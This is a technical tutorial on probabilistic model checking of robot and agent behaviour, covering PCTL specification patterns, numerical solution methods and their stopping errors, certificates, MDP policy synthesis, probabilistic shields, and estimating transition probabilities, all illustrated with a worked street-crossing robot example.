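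PCTL cannot always express the probability of completing a task with several stages. Parker, for example, describes a navigation system for mobile robots with the task ¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ F zone4). PCTL does not allow a P directly in front of this formula, because F zone4 has no P of its own. Adding one, as in P≥0.9[¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ P≥0.9[F zone4])], excludes runs that complete the task from a zone 1 state where the probability of reaching zone 4 was below 0.9, so the requirement is no longer about the probability of completing the task. PCTL* avoids this by allowing any LTL formula after P. The task formula also does not match its description, "patrol zones 1 then 4, without passing through zone 3", because it forbids zone 3 only until the robot reaches zone 1. The matching formula is ¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ (¬zone3 U zone4)).

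### Requirement patterns

Most requirements resemble earlier ones, so researchers have collected templates, called patterns. *Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties* (Grunske, 2008) presents ProProST, a catalogue of patterns for probabilistic requirements. According to the abstract for a talk by Grunske in RWTH Aachen's *MOVES Seminar*, the catalogue is meant to help practitioners formulate such properties correctly. The talk also covered using the PRISM model checker to automate a probabilistic version of failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. *Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns* (Autili, Grunske and colleagues, 2015) later combined probabilistic patterns with patterns for ordering and timing, using one structured English grammar.

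Menghi and colleagues first published 22 patterns for what a mobile robot should do, such as visiting places in order, patrolling, avoiding a place until some condition holds, or reacting to an event. Their later catalogue, QUARTET, adds 22 patterns for quantities such as time, energy and probability. Nine are elementary, such as "maximize", "at most" and "within". The other thirteen concern particular needs, such as a timeout or a required level of confidence. An engineer combines the two kinds in a small specification language, and a tool translates the result into PRCTL, which is PCTL extended with rewards (numbers attached to states or steps that can represent quantities such as energy use).

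Menghi and colleagues derived the patterns partly from 51 requirements in robotics and software papers from 2014 to 2019, and partly from their own judgement about what else people would need. They then tested the catalogue on 21 requirements from papers published in 2020 and 2021. The patterns could express 20 of them, and the tool could translate 15 of those 20 into PRCTL, so an engineer would have no formula to check for the other 6 of the 21. Some of this is a limit of the logics rather than of the catalogue, as Menghi and colleagues say that no existing logic covers all their patterns, which include a requirement to space robots evenly over an area. The catalogue may also fit the requests of paying customers less well, because the test requirements came from research papers.

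Ye and Woodcock offer controlled English instead of a fixed list of patterns. Their language, RoboCertProb, is based on PCTL*, and their tool converts its sentences into properties for PRISM. Engineers can refer to the states and variables of their own diagrams without seeing the program counters and locks that the translation adds. They have used RoboCertProb on the controllers of an industrial painting robot and an agricultural robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light.

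Templates prevent many syntax errors, but the engineer still has to decide what the probability covers. Menghi and colleagues' collection includes the requirement "In 95% of mission executions, the robot achieves its mission". For a single mission, the natural formula is P≥0.95[F done], which sets no deadline and permits a collision on the way if the robot can continue afterwards. For a robot that runs many missions, the same formula requires only that it finish at least one of them with probability at least 0.95. The requirement applies to each mission, so it needs the nested form P≥1[G(start → P≥0.95[¬collision U≤n done])], where n is a deadline the engineer must choose.

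## Computing a PCTL verdict on a Markov chain

Like a CTL checker, a PCTL checker computes the set of states that satisfy each subformula, working from the innermost outwards. It must also handle the P operator, which CTL lacks. For P≤0.0015[F collision], the checker computes the probability of F collision from every state, then keeps the states where this probability is at most 0.0015.

### States with probability 0 or 1

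The checker first runs two searches that use only which steps are possible, not their probabilities. On the crossing robot's chain, the first search runs backwards from the collision state. It reaches crossing and then waiting, but not arrived, so the probability of reaching collision from arrived is 0.

The second search runs backwards from the states with probability 0, without passing through collision. It also reaches crossing and waiting. Any state it misses has probability 1, because the chain can never get from there to a state where a collision is impossible. Here the search misses only collision itself.

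For a formula Φ₁ U Φ₂, both searches pass only through states that satisfy Φ₁ but not Φ₂. States that satisfy neither Φ₁ nor Φ₂ have probability 0 from the start.

Sometimes the searches alone decide whether a property holds. For P≥1[F(arrived ∨ collision)], every state has a path to one of the two final states, so every state reaches one of them with probability 1. Katoen points out that results from the graph also have no rounding error.

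### Equations for the remaining states

Waiting and crossing are left. Writing w and c for their collision probabilities, the checker sets up one equation for each:

- w = 0.5w + 0.5c
- c = 0.018w + 0.98 × 0 + 0.002 × 1

Each equation averages the probabilities of the next states, weighted by how likely each step is. The first gives w = c. Substituting this into the second gives 0.982c = 0.002, so both probabilities are 0.002/0.982 = 1/491, or about 0.00204. This is more than 0.0015, so the formula is false at the kerb.

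The equations have only one solution because the first search set the probability for arrived to 0. Without that search, the equation for arrived would be a = a, which any number satisfies. Setting all four probabilities to 1 would then solve every equation, and the robot would seem certain to collide.

As in CTL, the checker can now label the states that satisfy the formula, so it can evaluate nested formulas with the same method.

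### Formulas with a step bound

Computing X means adding up, for each state, the probabilities of the steps into the target set. Bounded until repeats this calculation for each step up to the bound. The probability of a collision within n steps is the average of the next states' probabilities of a collision within n − 1 steps, weighted by the probability of moving to each state. Each round multiplies the transition matrix by the previous round's list of probabilities.

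| Steps allowed | From waiting | From crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.002018 |
| 4 | 0.001759 | 0.002027 |

The probability of a collision within four steps from waiting is 0.5 × 0.0015 + 0.5 × 0.002018 = 0.001759. The robot therefore satisfies P≤0.0015[F≤3 collision] but violates P≤0.0015[F≤4 collision].

Checking a bound of 4,000 steps takes 4,000 rounds. Repeatedly squaring the matrix would take only about a dozen multiplications, but Katoen warns that this fills the matrix with non-zero entries. A large model is manageable mainly because most entries in its matrix are zero.

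### The cost of a check

The total time is at most proportional to the product of the formula's length, its largest step bound, and a polynomial in the size of the chain. The graph searches take linear time. The slowest part is an until without a step bound, because solving the equations directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of undecided states. A million undecided states would require around 10¹⁸ operations, or about thirty years at a billion operations per second.

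PRISM therefore solves the equations by repeated approximation instead of Gaussian elimination. Each round takes about one multiplication per possible step in the model. In a 2011 lecture, Katoen plots checking times for chains with up to millions of states, and none exceeds 100 seconds on a Pentium 4 laptop.

### Stopping too early

The simplest approximation method is value iteration. It repeats the step-bounded calculation without a fixed number of steps. The values rise towards the true probabilities, and the method stops when a round changes them by less than a small threshold. Forejt and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee that the error is also below the threshold. In one of their examples, the method stops when the change falls below 0.001, but the error is 0.00151.

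The error can be far larger. Suppose that at each step a patrol robot continues its patrol with probability 0.9999, ends it in an unsafe state with probability 0.00005, or ends it in a safe state with probability 0.00005. The two endings are equally likely, so the true probability of F unsafe is 0.5.

After n rounds, value iteration has reached 0.5 × (1 − 0.9999ⁿ), and the last round added 0.00005 × 0.9999ⁿ⁻¹. This increase falls below 0.000001 after about 39,000 rounds, when the value is about 0.49 and the true probability is 0.5. A checker that stops there wrongly accepts P≤0.495[F unsafe]. The remaining error is about 10,000 times the last change because the robot has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the patrol at each step.

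The crossing robot doesn't have this problem, since each round roughly halves the remaining error. The risk is greatest for agents that run for a long time and rarely finish.

A fixed stopping difference can be too coarse for very small thresholds. If the limit for a mission is 1 in 100,000, a stopping difference of 0.000001 is a tenth of that limit. Forejt and colleagues suggest that a relative difference, which divides the change by the value itself, may be more reliable when probabilities are very small.

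### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration adds a second calculation that starts at 1 for every undecided state and decreases. The true probability lies between the two values, so the error is at most their difference. For the patrol robot, the values after 39,000 rounds are about 0.49 and 0.51. The formula's limit of 0.495 lies between them, so the checker must continue. After about 46,000 rounds, the lower value passes 0.495, which refutes the formula. Narrowing the gap to 0.000001 takes about 138,000 rounds.

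Two later methods are designed to find a reliable upper bound with less computation. Sound value iteration (2018) also tracks the probability that the run is still undecided. After one step of the patrol, the run has been decided with probability 0.0001, which includes a probability of 0.00005 that the robot has reached the unsafe state. Every later step repeats these odds, so the method divides 0.00005 by 0.0001 and gets 0.5 immediately. Optimistic value iteration (2020) runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests the guess. If the test fails, it iterates further and guesses again.

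*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, published in 2026, compares the main algorithms on three benchmark sets, with both floating-point and exact arithmetic. It calls (optimistic) value iteration "a sensible default" but recommends other algorithms in specific settings.

An interval around the probability can't determine the verdict when the probability equals the threshold. For P≤0.5[F unsafe], the upper bound stays above 0.5 and the lower bound stays below it, however long the computation runs. Exact arithmetic can determine the verdict because it uses fractions and never rounds. In a large model, these fractions can grow very long and require more time and memory. The result is also exact only for the probabilities written in the model, which may be wrong.

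### Certificates

A user can avoid trusting the checker's code by asking for a certificate, a small proof that a separate program can verify. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) lists four reasons to want one: ordinary bugs, algorithms with unnoticed unsoundness, rounding errors, and faults in third-party libraries.

Their certificate for an upper bound is a list of numbers, one for each state. The verifier replaces each number outside the target with the weighted average of its successors' numbers. If no number rises, all of them are upper bounds. For the crossing robot, the list could be 0.0021 each for waiting and crossing, 0 for arrived and 1 for collision. Waiting stays at 0.0021, and crossing falls to 0.002 + 0.018 × 0.0021 = 0.0020378, so the collision probability is at most 0.0021.

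The same test shows that the patrol robot's result is false. If 0.49 were an upper bound, the average would not exceed 0.49, but it is 0.9999 × 0.49 + 0.00005 = 0.490001.

For a lower bound, the numbers must not fall, but this check alone is not enough, because setting every state to 1 would pass even though the arrived state can never lead to a collision. The certificate therefore also includes, for each state that can reach the target, a number of steps within which it can do so. A state with no such number must have a lower bound of 0.

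Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, another widely used probabilistic model checker, and wrote a verifier that they proved correct with a proof assistant. Two of their methods, one using exact arithmetic and the other using interval iteration with protection against rounding errors, together solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark cases. Adding certificates typically made the exact method take up to twice as long and the interval method 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with more than ten million states usually ran out of time.

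Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, probably because of rounding. A certificate can be invalid even when the probability is nearly correct, since a number may rise only in its last digit. Rounding the lower values down and the upper values up helped, as did mixing each new value with the old one.

The verified part starts with the finished model. Nobody has verified the code that builds it from the engineer's description, so a valid certificate would not rule out a mistake in that code.

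Farkas certificates, an older design, come from linear programming. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that a Farkas certificate shows that the probability in the initial state meets one fixed bound, whereas a fixed point certificate bounds the probability in every state. Nested formulas need bounds in every state, and the paper describes a modified Farkas certificate that provides them.

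### Default settings in PRISM and Storm

By default, PRISM 4.11 uses neither interval iteration nor exact arithmetic. For Markov chains, it uses the Jacobi method, which solves each equation for its own unknown in every round. For the patrol robot, x = 0.9999x + 0.00005 becomes x = 0.00005/0.0001, so PRISM should find 0.5 at once.

This advantage mostly disappears if the patrol alternates between two rooms and can end only in the second. According to *Solution methods and options*, PRISM stops iterating when the largest relative change falls below 0.000001, and reports an error if it reaches 10,000 rounds. The two-room patrol would need about 92,000 rounds, so the user would get an error instead of a false pass. If the user raised the limit enough, the result would be about 0.49505.

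With a faster loop, PRISM can return a wrong verdict without any error message. If each visit to the second room ends the patrol with probability 0.002, split equally between safe and unsafe, the default test should stop after about 7,600 rounds at 0.49975. P≤0.4999[F unsafe] would then pass although the true value is 0.5. The error is small, but anyone with a result this close to the threshold should rerun the check with `-exact` or with `-intervaliter`, which PRISM has offered since 2017.

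If a state has no outgoing steps, PRISM by default adds a step from the state to itself and prints a warning. A robot that reaches a situation the modeller forgot to describe then stays there forever, and the check counts this as never colliding. The switch `-nofixdl` turns this behaviour off.

Storm can run exact policy iteration or interval iteration, among other methods, so a report of a Storm result should include the method and the precision along with the verdict.

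### Counterexamples as sets of paths

One path to a collision refutes AG ¬collision, but it does not refute P≤0.0015[F collision], which permits some collisions. The evidence has to be a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than 0.0015. The three most probable paths are enough:

| Path | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| waiting, crossing, collision | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| waiting, waiting, crossing, collision | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
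| waiting, waiting, waiting, crossing, collision | 0.00025 | 0.00175 |

The combined probability of the first two paths only equals the limit, which the formula allows, so the third is necessary. A checker can find such paths with a shortest-path algorithm if it gives each step a length of −log(probability). The shortest path is then the most probable, and the algorithm lists further paths until the combined probability of all the paths found exceeds the limit.

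Paths that arrive can't show that a lower bound such as P≥0.999[F arrived] fails, so the checker can instead collect paths into states from which arrival is impossible, until their total probability exceeds 0.001. For the crossing robot, the first two paths in the table are enough to exceed it.

The list can become useless even for a tiny model. Refuting P≤0.495[F unsafe] on the original patrol robot takes about 46,000 paths, which differ only in how long the robot patrols before it enters the unsafe state. A smaller piece of the model, called a witnessing subsystem, explains the failure better. Here it consists of the patrolling state, the unsafe state and the steps between them, which give a 0.5 probability of reaching the unsafe state even if every other step counts as safe. Chatterjee and colleagues note that verifying a witnessing subsystem takes more computation than verifying a certificate.

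This changes how an engineer uses a counterexample to debug an agent. A path that violates a CTL invariant ends in a state that should have been unreachable, so the engineer can look for the step that should not exist. In the table above, the designers expected and accepted every step, but the bad outcomes are too frequent in total, so the engineer has to look for what the paths have in common.

Here the paths share the step from crossing to collision and differ only in how long the robot waits. Making the robot wait longer would therefore not lower its risk per mission. Reducing the probability of that step from 0.002 to 0.00147, with the robot arriving in those cases instead, would be enough to meet the limit. In a more complicated agent, the total probability may come from hundreds of unrelated, rare failures, and repairing the most probable path would then barely change the result.

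Version 4.11 of PRISM added counterexamples for the CTL formula AG. For a probabilistic formula, users can export the probability computed for each state and look for steps where the risk jumps. In the crossing robot example, waiting and crossing both have the value 1/491, so setting out adds no risk for a robot that will eventually set out anyway, and the risk jumps at the step into collision.

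## Agents that can choose: checking every policy and finding a safe one

When a model leaves the robot's choices open, the probability of a collision depends on the policy. PCTL therefore requires each bound to hold under every policy. A state of an MDP satisfies P≥0.99[φ] if, under every policy, a path from that state satisfies φ with probability at least 0.99.

### Minimum and maximum probabilities

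A checker can't try the policies one by one, because there are infinitely many. For a lower bound such as P≥0.99, it computes the lowest probability under any policy and compares it with the threshold. For an upper bound, it computes the highest. A query for the probability itself must specify the minimum or the maximum, so tools accept Pmin=?[φ] and Pmax=?[φ].

These are the results for three policies of the crossing robot:

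| Policy | Probability of collision | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| always hold | 0 | 0 |
| go once, then hold if back at the kerb | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| always go | 0.00204 | 0.998 |

No policy is more likely to collide or to arrive than "always go". That policy avoids a collision with probability 0.998, so every policy satisfies P≥0.99[G ¬collision]. P≥0.99[F arrived] fails because the policy "always hold" arrives with probability below 0.99.

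Never crossing is also the robot's safest policy, so a search for the lowest collision risk will return it unless the requirement includes arrival, as in P≥0.99[¬collision U arrived].

Another option is to exclude idle policies from the check. Forejt and colleagues define the truth of a formula relative to a class of policies, usually all policies. Suppose the class contains only policies under which a robot at the kerb eventually sets out with probability 1. The minimum probability of arrival is then 0.998, so P≥0.99[F arrived] passes. As with a fairness constraint in CTL, this behaviour is an assumption about the real robot that the checker does not test.

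To find the maximum probability of a collision, the checker uses the same equations as for a Markov chain, but takes the largest value among the available actions. With w for waiting and c for crossing, they are:

- w = max(w, c)
- c = 0.018w + 0.002

The first w inside the maximum is the value of holding, which leads back to waiting. This term gives the equations many solutions, including w = 1 and c = 0.02. The correct solution is the smallest, w = c = 1/491, which value iteration finds by starting at 0 and working upwards. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a university lecture by Pranger (2025), also gives a linear program that minimises the sum of all the values while keeping each value at least as large as the weighted average for every available action.

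Interval iteration, which also works downwards from 1, gets stuck here because holding keeps the upper value for waiting at 1. The checker first has to remove such loops from the model.

PCTL checking on an MDP takes time polynomial in the size of the model and linear in the length of the formula, if the step bounds are not too large. Policies that depend only on the current state can achieve the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching a target when there is no deadline.

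With a deadline, the best action can depend on the time left, so the best policy may have to keep track of how many steps remain. Suppose Forejt and colleagues' machine, which can attempt its task in a safe or a risky way, has time for two attempts but not for recovering from a failure. Two safe attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of success, succeed with probability 0.51, and an immediate risky attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. The best policy is a safe attempt followed by a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

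### What a choice stands for

An engineer can pick the best of the agent's own choices but has to assume the worst of the environment's, so a model that contains both kinds can give a useless result. Suppose the modeller adds a driver to the crossing state. An attentive driver leaves the probabilities as they were, while a distracted one raises the probability of a collision to 0.05 and lowers that of arrival to 0.932. The probability of arrival then depends on how the two sets of choices are combined:

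| Robot's choices | Driver's choices | Probability of arrival | Query that computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst | worst | 0 | Pmin=?[F arrived] |
| best | best | 0.998 | Pmax=?[F arrived] |
| best | worst | 0.949 | neither |

The engineer needs the third row, the probability that a well-programmed robot can guarantee against any driver. The minimum is computed with a robot that refuses to cross, and the maximum with a driver who cooperates. The engineer can fix the robot's policy as "always go" and compute the minimum over the driver's choices. To search over the robot's policies as well, the engineer needs a stochastic game, in which the robot and the driver are separate players.

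A mixed model does give a clear answer when a requirement must hold whatever both parties do. P≤0.06[F collision] holds here because the maximum collision probability over all choices is 0.051. If it failed, the engineer would still have to find out whether a different robot policy could meet the bound.

A choice in an MDP can also represent a fact that the modeller does not know, such as whether the robot's brakes are worn. A policy can resolve this choice differently on every crossing, although worn brakes do not recover between crossings. If a requirement holds under every policy, that result is still reliable, but a failure may be a false alarm. Maximising over such a choice makes no sense, because it treats the condition of the brakes as something the robot can control.

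In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues modelled a drone that searches a grid for objects and carries them to a depot. In their first model, the drone followed a fixed controller, and choice represented uncertainty about how long its actions took. To have PRISM find a better controller, they had to remove the uncertain durations and use choice for the controller's decisions instead. They note that a stochastic game could have kept the two uses of choice separate, but that the available tools did not scale to models of this size.

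The first controller recharged only when the battery fell below a set level. PRISM found that recharging when the drone was close to its base was better. In one layout of a 28-cell grid, this cut the expected mission time from 285.8 to 138.0 and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975. The model behind the new controller left no durations open, so these results do not cover the worst case for delays.

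Giaquinta and colleagues also had to keep the controller from using information that a real drone would not have. A policy in an MDP can depend on anything in the state and on every fixed number in the model. If the model fixes the positions of the objects, the optimal policy flies straight to them. They therefore replaced the positions with a probability. If two objects remain and ten cells are unexplored, each unexplored cell contains an object with probability 2/10. Anyone who synthesises a policy should check for such leaks, because they make the policy look much better than any real agent could be.

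### Negated and nested formulas

A formula that contains a negation can be true of an MDP but false of the Markov chain obtained by fixing one of its policies. At the kerb, P≥1[X waiting] means that the robot is certain to be waiting at the next step under every policy. This is false because some policies choose to go, so ¬P≥1[X waiting] is true of the MDP. But if the engineer fixes the policy that always chooses to hold, the robot is certain to be waiting at the next step, so ¬P≥1[X waiting] is false of the resulting Markov chain.

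On a Markov chain, P<1[X waiting] is equivalent to ¬P≥1[X waiting]. On an MDP, P<1[X waiting] requires every policy to have some chance of leaving the kerb, so the policy that always holds makes it false. P≥1[X waiting] is also false in the same state, because some other policy can leave the kerb.

An implication contains a hidden negation, which is easier to overlook. Suppose an engineer wants to require that any robot that arrives reliably also collides rarely, and writes

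P≥0.99[F arrived] → P≤0.001[F collision]

This formula is true at the kerb because the policy that always holds makes its premise false. But the policy "always go" arrives with probability 0.998 and collides with probability 0.00204, about twice the limit. A formula that puts an upper bound around a nested formula, such as P≤0.1[F P≥1[X waiting]], can also hold on the MDP but fail under a particular policy. If a formula has no P inside a negation, a premise or an upper bound, and it holds on the MDP, then it holds under every policy.

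An engineer can use negation to check whether a suitable policy exists. As Forejt and colleagues explain, ¬P<0.99[F arrived] means that under some policy the robot arrives with probability at least 0.99. Similarly, ¬P>0[F collision] means that under some policy the robot never risks a collision. Both formulas are true at the kerb, so their conjunction is too, but no single policy achieves both goals. The first formula is true because the robot could go, and the second because it could hold.

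The same thing happens when one P stands inside another. Each P considers all policies from the state it applies to, regardless of the policy that led there. For requirements about what remains possible, this is exactly right. In an MDP with a stop action, the requirement that stopping stays possible is

P≥1[G ¬P<1[F stopped]]

The formula means that, whatever the robot has done so far, some policy from that point on is certain to stop it. But if the stop action is the robot's own, this only means that the robot could stop itself. For an operator's stop button, the inner part of the formula should vary only the operator's choices, and the stop must work whatever the robot does. This again requires a game.

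In other requirements, the change of policy defeats the purpose. The formula ¬P<1[G ¬P<0.99[F arrived]] is made true at the kerb by the policy of holding forever, although it seems to describe a robot that is always on course to arrive. At every step, a different policy could still take the robot across with probability 0.998, so the robot can put off crossing indefinitely without violating the formula.

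### Finding a policy

For a single bound on the probability of reaching a state, finding a policy takes little extra computation beyond the check itself. As the checker computes the maximum probability, it records which action produced that maximum in each state. The recorded actions form an optimal policy, which needs neither memory nor randomness.

When the checker has finished computing the maximum probability of arrival, holding and going tie at 0.998 at the kerb, because a robot that holds can still go later. A program that picks hold based on these values will produce a robot that never arrives. Forejt and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by replacing a recorded action only when the new action strictly increases the value. Holding never increases the value at the kerb, so the algorithm records going as its choice.

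Finding one policy that meets several bounds is harder. Suppose the crossing robot's probability of colliding must be at most 0.001. Under any policy that crosses, the robot is 490 times as likely to arrive as to collide (0.98/0.002), so it can arrive with probability at most 0.49.

The robot can achieve 0.49 by making one random decision at the start. With probability 0.491 it tries to cross, trying again whenever it ends up back at the kerb, and otherwise it holds forever. This takes both randomness and memory. A memoryless policy with any positive chance of going at each step will eventually go, which brings the collision risk to 0.00204. A policy without randomness either never crosses or takes a risk of at least 0.002 on its first crossing.

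An engineer might well reject this policy because it meets the limit only by keeping the robot at home on about half of its missions. A pedestrian who encounters the robot on the road faces the same danger as before. The calculation shows that no other policy can help, so the engineer has to make the crossing safer or accept more risk.

In larger models, a linear program can do this calculation. Its variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. For every state, the expected number of entries must equal the expected number of exits, and each requirement adds an inequality. If the program has a solution, the policy should choose each action in each state with probability proportional to its variable. Forejt and colleagues extend the method to several LTL requirements at once, and to maximising one probability while the others stay within their bounds.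 For LTL requirements, the running time is still polynomial in the size of the model but can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas.

### Why general PCTL objectives are undecidable

No algorithm can always determine whether there is a single policy under which an arbitrary PCTL formula, with nested P operators, is true. *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2006) proves this even for formulas whose only temporal operators are P=5/8[F …], P=1[F …], P>0[F …] and P=1[G …].

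Their proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers that can only increase a counter, decrease it, or test whether it is zero, yet no algorithm can predict in general what they will do. Brázdil and colleagues translate each machine into an MDP and a formula. A policy with memory can simulate a run of the machine through its choices, and the formula is true only if the simulation follows the machine's rules. An algorithm that decided whether a suitable policy exists would therefore also decide an undecidable question about the machine. Any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 5/8.

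The problem remains undecidable for policies with finite memory, although a systematic search will eventually find such a policy if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever. For policies with unlimited memory, even this kind of search is impossible in general.

This result is consistent with the polynomial-time check at the start of the section. That check considers all policies again at each P operator, so it can solve a separate minimum or maximum problem for each one. When a single policy must satisfy the whole formula, these problems cannot be solved separately. The result does not affect engineers who already have a policy. If that policy has finite memory, it turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, on which any PCTL formula is easy to check.

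Restricting the policies or the formulas makes the search decidable:

| Restriction | Difficulty of deciding whether a policy exists |
|---|---|
| policies without memory or randomness | NP-complete |
| policies without memory | solvable in polynomial space |
| formulas with no bounds other than 0 and 1 | EXPTIME-complete |

The third result comes from *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes with Qualitative Branching Time Objectives* by Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera. Their algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the formula but polynomial in the size of the MDP. One of their examples shows that the policy it finds may need a counter that can grow without limit.

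In a version of their example, a robot has two radio links, a and b, both working at the start of each round. In each round the robot chooses one link to keep working. The other drops out briefly with probability 3/4 and keeps working with probability 1/4. The requirement is that whenever a link works, it has a positive probability of working forever without interruption.

If the robot always favours link a, link b is certain to drop out eventually, which violates the requirement. A successful policy keeps a counter that starts at 1, rises by one whenever a link drops out and falls by one whenever both survive. When the counter reaches 0, the robot starts favouring the other link and resets the counter to 1. Since the counter is more likely to rise than to fall, it has a 2/3 chance of never reaching 0 from 1, so the favoured link may work forever. The other link may also work forever, because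 if both links survive enough rounds in a row, it becomes the favourite before it has dropped out. No policy with finite memory meets this requirement.

### Probabilistic shields

A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's most dangerous actions and lets it choose among the rest. Shields are useful for agents that learn by trial and error, since these agents have to try actions before they know which are good. To build a shield, the engineer needs an MDP that describes how actions can lead to unsafe states, but does not need a model of how the agent reasons.

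In Pranger's version, the engineer chooses a number of steps n and a risk limit γ. For each action in each state, the algorithm computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It gets these probabilities from value iteration, which computes a value for every action anyway. The shield blocks every action for which this probability is above γ.

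In Pranger's example, a robot moves on a grid with lava along one edge. The shield uses a limit of 0.05 and a horizon of two steps. In the row next to the lava, it allows only the move directly away, which has a risk of 0.0318 because the robot sometimes slips. One row further out, it allows every move, with a risk of 0.0273 for moving towards the lava and 0.0009 for each of the others.

The limit applies to each decision separately, so it does not bound the risk of a whole run. Suppose the robot keeps returning to that second row and stepping towards the lava, perhaps because it has learned of a reward nearby. The shield allows the step every time. After 100 such trips, the probability that the robot has landed in the lava is about 94%, although no single decision exceeded the 5% limit.

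A limit of 0 with an unlimited horizon does give a lasting guarantee. If the initial state has a minimum risk of 0, every allowed action leads only to states that also have a minimum risk of 0, so the agent can never reach an unsafe state. However, such a shield is usually too strict for agents that move among cars or people, and it would never allow the crossing robot to leave the kerb.

A horizon that is too short can make a shield useless. With n = 1, going has a risk of 0 on the crossing robot, because no collision can happen in the step from the kerb to the road, so the shield allows it whatever the limit. Once the robot is on the road, its only action has a risk of 0.002, and blocking it would leave the robot with no action. A shield therefore needs a rule for states in which every action exceeds the limit, such as always allowing the least risky one. With n = 2, the risk of going includes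 a possible collision on the road. If γ is 0.001, the shield blocks going, and the robot stays safe at the kerb but never crosses.

An engineer can find out what a shield guarantees over a whole mission by deleting the blocked actions from the MDP and computing the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state within the mission's length. No policy that the shield permits can exceed this maximum, so the bound holds whatever the agent learns, provided the MDP's probabilities are correct. In the lava example, this calculation would show the danger of repeated trips, and the engineer could then lower γ or lengthen the horizon.

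## Where the transition probabilities come from

A checker computes the crossing robot's mission risk from a table in which a crossing ends in a collision with probability 0.002. Someone has to estimate that probability, and more computation can't correct a bad estimate as it can rounding and stopping errors. Suppose the engineer knows only that the probability is between 0.001 and 0.004. If 98% of crossings still end in arrival, the risk per mission is between 0.001/0.981 and 0.004/0.984, or about 0.0010 and 0.0041. P≥0.997[G ¬collision] passes at the estimate of 0.002, where the robot avoids a collision with probability 0.998, but fails in the worst case, where that probability is 0.996.

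### How much data a small probability needs

If the robot's collision rate were 0.002 or higher, the probability of n crossings without a collision would be at most 0.998ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 1,497. About 1,500 collision-free crossings therefore bound the rate by 0.002 at 95% confidence. The crossing robot, with a rate of exactly 0.002, would probably not produce such a record, since it averages three collisions in 1,500 crossings. With one collision, the same bound requires about 2,370 crossings. For the limit of 1 in 100,000 per mission, which came from allowing a 1% risk over 1,000 missions, the engineer would need about 300,000 collision-free missions.

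Estimating the rate takes more data than bounding it. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent trials are enough to put the estimate within ε of the true probability, with at most a δ chance of error. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.8 million crossings, which would include some 3,700 collisions. The number is large because Hoeffding's bound must hold for every possible probability, including those near 1/2, which need the most trials. Massart's bound also uses the observed rate and needs about 20,000 crossings if that rate is 0.002, so a requirement of millions of runs may be due to the choice of bound.

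All these calculations assume that the crossings are independent and resemble the ones the robot will make later. Data from fifteen hundred crossings of an empty road at dawn, for example, would be of very little use for estimating the probabilities at rush hour.

If the robot has never collided, dividing collisions by crossings gives an estimated collision probability of 0. The model then has no transition to collision, so P≥1[G ¬collision] passes even if the robot has made only one crossing. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a small amount to the count of every transition known to be possible. With 1,000 safe crossings, three possible outcomes and 1 added to each count, the estimated collision probability is 1/1,003. The modeller must know beforehand which transitions are possible and must choose the amount to add, since the data doesn't determine it.

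### Intervals in place of single numbers

In an interval MDP, each transition has a range of probabilities, and the checker computes the best and worst results that any values within the ranges can produce. Here is the crossing state with made-up ranges for all three outcomes:

| Next state | Range | Values with the highest risk | Values with the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrived | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.989 |
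| waiting | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.01 |
| collision | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

To find the highest risk, the checker first assigns each next state its lowest probability. These add up to 0.981, and the checker distributes the remaining 0.019 starting with the most dangerous state. Collision gets 0.003, which brings it to its maximum, and waiting gets the other 0.016. Value iteration repeats this in every round because the ranking of the states can change as their values do. The mission risk is again between about 0.0010 and 0.0041.

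Checking a property can now give one of three results. P≥0.995[G ¬collision] holds for all values in the ranges, and P≥0.999[G ¬collision] fails for all of them. P≥0.997[G ¬collision] is undecided, so the engineer has to collect more data or make the robot safer.

Robust MDPs generalise this to other sets of possible distributions and let engineers choose a policy by its worst case. Suppose the robot could also cross at a second place, where a long record puts the collision rate between 0.0025 and 0.003. A robust policy crosses there because the worst-case rate is lower than at the first place, even though the first place has the lower estimate, 0.002.

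The guarantee is only as strong as the confidence that all the ranges are right. If twenty ranges each have a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is only 36%. To be 95% sure of all twenty, the engineer can compute each at 99.75% confidence, which makes them wider. The worst case may also combine values that never occur together, since the checker can pick a new value at each visit to a state. As with the worn brakes, a failure may therefore be a false alarm, though a pass is still reliable.

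### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking replaces the equations with sampling. A program generates runs, tests the formula on each one, and estimates the formula's probability from the fraction of runs that satisfy it. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the method works on simulators far too large for a numerical checker. The guarantee is statistical, for example that the estimate is within 0.001 of the simulator's true probability with 95% confidence. If the simulator draws its collisions from the table with 0.002 in it, then 1.8 million simulated missions only recover the 0.00204 that the equations gave directly, and add no information about the road.

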